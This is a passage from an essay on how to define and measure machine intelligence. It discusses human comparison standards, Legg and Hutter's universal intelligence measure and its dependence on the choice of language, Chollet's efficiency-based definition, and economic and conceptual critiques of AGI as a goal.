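The reply also objected to measuring a puzzle's difficulty by the length of its solution. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a simple rule gives each one. A river-crossing puzzle takes fewer moves, but finding them requires more searching.

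The first two objections can't explain all of the results. One reasoning model could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed to get three pairs across the river, which is possible and takes only 11. The river puzzle may require a harder search, as the reply suggests, or the model may have seen far more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in its training. If familiarity explains the difference, the success with five discs is less impressive than it looks. The Apple study had no human control group, so it doesn't show how many people would have solved the river puzzle.

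*The Illusion of Thinking* is out of date as a claim about a fundamental limit on reasoning, because AI systems found computer-checked proofs in 2026. Those systems could discard their failed attempts, so their success doesn't show that a single model could write out 32,767 moves without an error. But few people would use that task to test whether somebody can think.

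## Is human performance the right standard for machines?

A human control group shows whether a machine's mistakes are unusual, but the breadth standard goes further and treats human performance as the measure of intelligence itself. Many companies also treat matching people as a goal. That needs a separate defence, because a useful measure need not be a goal, just as a doctor can compare a child's height with the average without trying to make every child average.

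### The case for comparing machines with people

People are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. Anyone who proposes a different standard has to show that it measures intelligence, which is hard to do without checking what it implies about people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter looked for a standard that doesn't depend on people, and they noticed the difficulty when they considered animals. Psychologists can check a child's test score against later success at school, but there is no obvious equivalent for an ant. Legg and Hutter remarked that if survival or number of offspring counted as success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

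A human comparison is also easy to understand. If a program translates better than half of professional translators, a customer knows roughly what to expect from it. A score of 0.43 on an abstract scale means little until someone finds out what machines with that score can do.

Comparing machines with people also helps show which work machines can take over. An employer considering buying a machine, or a government preparing for job losses, needs to know whether the machine can do what workers do now. Human performance is the right standard for that purpose even if the machine isn't intelligent, so Nilsson's employment test is useful even to people with no interest in the nature of thought.

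### How general are people?

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the first ARC test, compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and climbing, so factor analysis would find a general factor of fitness, much like the *g* factor in intelligence tests. But the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus or in most of the ocean. Chollet thinks the mind is specialised in the same way. People can very quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and practically helpless in four.

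Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, conclude in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is now fairly easy to write a program that plays far better. In their view, people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

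Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already rejected this view, and Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

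They are right about real people, but "general" doesn't usually mean "able to do everything". People are general in the same sense as a general practitioner, who treats many kinds of illness and sends some patients to specialists.

A test specialised to humans works less well for the most capable machines. Once every good chess program beats every person, a comparison with people can't show which program is better, so programmers have the programs play each other. Legg and Hutter had a similar objection to using IQ for machines. An IQ score only places someone within a group, while some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the group would change whenever the technology did. A test limited to tasks people can do will also miss any ability that people lack.

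### Intelligence unlike ours

Turing worried that a machine might think very differently from us, and he pointed out that his imitation game would be just as unfair in reverse. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. A machine in the ordinary game has to hide its strengths, for example by getting sums wrong and making typing errors. Legg and Hutter mention a contest in which a judge mistook a real person for a machine because, the judge said, no human being would know so much about Shakespeare.

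The breadth standard avoids much of this unfairness because it requires results as good as people's, whether or not they look human. A machine is not penalised for multiplying instantly. But every missing human ability is still a shortfall under this standard. A machine that made great discoveries in chemistry but never recognised sarcasm would fail a strict version of it, but it would be strange to call that machine unintelligent. Matching people in many fields is therefore much better evidence of intelligence than failing to do so is of its absence.

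Critics of the human standard often bring up aircraft. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* points out that aeronautical engineers don't try to build machines that fly so much like pigeons that they fool other pigeons. This is a good argument against requiring a machine to imitate people or copy how they think. It is a weaker argument against comparing machines' results with people's, because engineers can describe an aircraft's speed, range and load without mentioning birds, while intelligence has no agreed units, although Legg and Hutter tried to supply one.

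### Reward in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

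They limit the total reward in any environment to 1 and define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, meaning all those whose behaviour a computer program could simulate, including behaviour that involves chance. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

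The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. But the formula

2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48

also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. An intelligence test marks 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. It plays chess superbly but fails in even the simplest environments of other kinds, where a crude program that records which actions brought rewards would do fairly well. Because the measure counts only results, Legg and Hutter would accept Block's table of stored answers as highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. They write that they "simply do not care" how it does so.

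They weren't sure how people would score. Much of the brain processes sensory information, so people might do no better than some learning programs in environments made of arbitrary symbols. If a short program did beat people, we would have to decide whether to lower our opinion of people or of the measure. Most of us would probably doubt the measure, which suggests that we still check any definition of intelligence against people.

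The measure is also hard to apply in practice, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents in a large random sample of environments. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), the measure's major downside is that it is only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

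### Changing the language changes the ranking

A deeper problem is that the length of a description depends on the language. A programming language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess very briefly, while another may need several pages. Suppose there are only two environments. In one language, the shortest description of the first is one bit long and that of the second is three bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. In another language the lengths are the other way round:

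| | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.1125 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.425 | 0.575 |

Agent A is slightly more intelligent than agent B in the first language, but B is about five times as intelligent as A in the second, though neither has changed its behaviour.

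Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking could change. They noted that the weights can differ only by a limited amount, because a program in one language will run in another with a translator added. If the longer of the two translators takes *c* bits, no description grows or shrinks by more than *c* bits, so no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^*c*. But two bits were enough to reverse the order in the table, and even a very short translator of 1,000 bits allows a factor of about 10^301. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple languages to make little difference for highly intelligent machines.

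Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike proved how bad the problem can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that one can rig the language in favour of any behaviour that a computer can carry out. A simplified version of their argument goes as follows:

1. Choose a way of behaving, such as doing nothing.
2. Imagine an environment that gives the maximum reward to an agent that always does nothing, and gives no reward ever again to an agent that does something.
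3. Choose a language that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and divides the rest among all the other environments in their usual proportions.
4. An agent that does nothing now scores at least 0.999. An agent that acts at the first opportunity scores at most 0.001, however capable it is elsewhere.

The same trick works against AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same language. The rigged language is only slightly inconvenient for other purposes, because every ordinary environment keeps a thousandth of its former weight, so its description is about ten bits longer.

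Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural and hoped that somebody would find a natural one, though an earlier attempt had failed. One could require a language to have a short translator into some standard language, but the same objection applies to the choice of standard. People would have to choose it, and would presumably reject any language that ranked a stone above a chess champion.

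*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another objection. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the environments with shorter descriptions determine nearly the whole score. In ordinary text, 100 bits is about twelve letters. Treating a patient or running a school would take far more to describe, so an agent's ability at such work would hardly affect its score.

### Learning with little help

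Chollet considered a human frame of reference "necessary" and rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without one, but he did not want to judge machines by their skill at human tasks either. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters.

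Chollet concluded that developers can buy skill without producing general intelligence, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enough practice. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For each task, the idea of his formula is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system has from the start. Experience is the relevant new information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how far a good solution has to go beyond the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. For example, the practice examples might label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the next number is −0.1 and the right answer is "true", that rule fails. A learner that gives a new number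 the label of the nearest known example, here 0.15, gets it right.

Now take two learners that both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and that both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The quicker one needs experience of 0.3 and the slower one needs 0.7:

- quicker learner: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0
- slower learner: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5

The two systems are equal in skill, but by Chollet's definition the quicker learner is twice as intelligent on this task. The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over tasks and over the different courses of practice a system might get. Block's table would score almost nothing, because it contains every answer from the start and never has to generalise.

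The formula is not specific to humans, and in principle somebody could apply it to the tasks that matter to an octopus. For his test, however, Chollet would use tasks that people can do, because he thinks these are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present. He wants the tasks to assume only the knowledge that people are born with. According to the psychological theory of Core Knowledge, which he relies on, this covers objects (which hold together and persist), agents (which act in pursuit of goals), small numbers, and basic geometry. A fair test would therefore avoid words and even arrows, whose meaning people have to learn. Chollet would still measure machines against people, but he would compare how much experience each needs to reach the same level instead of how much each can do.

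Chollet's requirement is very hard to apply to language models. ARC Prize counted GPT-6 Astra's actions only from the start of each game, but the formula's denominator should also include anything useful Astra had already learned from its training data, and nobody knows how much that is. Chollet wrote that such a test should not be used for systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Taken strictly, that would exclude every current language model. His exact definitions also rely on the lengths of the shortest programs, so they depend on the choice of programming language, as Legg and Hutter's measure does.

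*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" can be reduced to it. Legg and Hutter had also objected to making efficiency part of the definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This objection doesn't quite apply to Chollet, who measures efficiency by information rather than brain size, and Legg and Hutter's own measure also rewards agents that learn quickly. Which definition is more useful depends on the question. An employer who needs a French interpreter tomorrow should ask how well the candidates speak French, but how fast they learn is the better question if the job will keep changing.

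### Matching people as a goal

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that aiming to imitate people has bad economic effects. According to his summary, quoted in *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022), workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines as machines become better substitutes for them. If machines instead augment workers, helping them do more, the workers can insist on a share of what they produce.

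Suppose a worker produces $200 worth of goods a day and a machine can do the same job for $50. The employer then has little reason to pay the worker more than $50. Now suppose a different machine raises the worker's output to $300 a day but is useless without the worker. The employer would lose the whole $300 if the worker left. Brynjolfsson thinks that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to build machines that replace workers. He wants to change the incentives rather than slow the technology down.

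*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have done too little to test it. A tool that lets one accountant do the work of three augments one and may replace the other two. The usual example of augmentation is Jeff Bezos's transformation of bookselling, but owners of bookshops that closed might see it as replacement. The paper also asks why Turing's test should be blamed for an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation. That is a fair defence of Turing, but Brynjolfsson's proposal about incentives doesn't depend on who is to blame. Even if Brynjolfsson is right, he has only given a reason not to make human performance the goal, and anyone worried about workers' bargaining power still has a strong reason to measure which of those workers' tasks machines can do.

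Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the goal more broadly in *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that the term makes people with different aims appear to agree, and they call for more specific and varied goals, with more people involved in choosing them. The best reply is that general claims would still need to be judged, because companies sell one system for many kinds of work and buyers need to know how broad its abilities are. A human standard can also be specific, as when a system is compared with the median accountant on listed tasks with stated tools.

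Aguilera Briones would keep the term but stop expecting evidence about machines to settle its meaning, because rival definitions value different achievements. He proposes asking who wrote each definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. These questions would help a government that might otherwise adopt a company's definition, though the government would still have to choose one.

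Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define as the ability to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They argue that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the existing ones fail. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already answered this objection in 2007, since the theorem assumes that all problems count equally and their measure gives simple environments more weight.

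SAI has the advantage of including abilities that people lack, but it still relies on the human standard. Half of the definition requires a machine to exceed people at any task they can do, which is a very high threshold. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open what makes a task useful. They also object that OpenAI's charter definition would need an ever-growing list of benchmarks, but measuring the speed of learning also requires somebody to choose particular tasks. They could answer that a varied sample of new tasks is enough, but a defender of the charter could say the same about a varied sample of jobs.

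Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and think that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. AlphaFold supports this view. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which no specialist had done. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a general system may succeed by having specialised parts. That may well be true, but it makes their prediction difficult to test, since any successful general system could turn out to be a collection of specialists.

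In a 2025 overview of AGI research, Michael Timothy Bennett treats intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an artificial scientist. This is a more definite goal than matching people at everything, and it emphasizes discovery. It is too strict as a test of general intelligence, because most people could not do a scientist's job without years of training. It is more convincing as a goal, though the systems of 2026 have only partly reached it. They have proved conjectures, but in Epoch AI's tests they had trouble telling which findings mattered.
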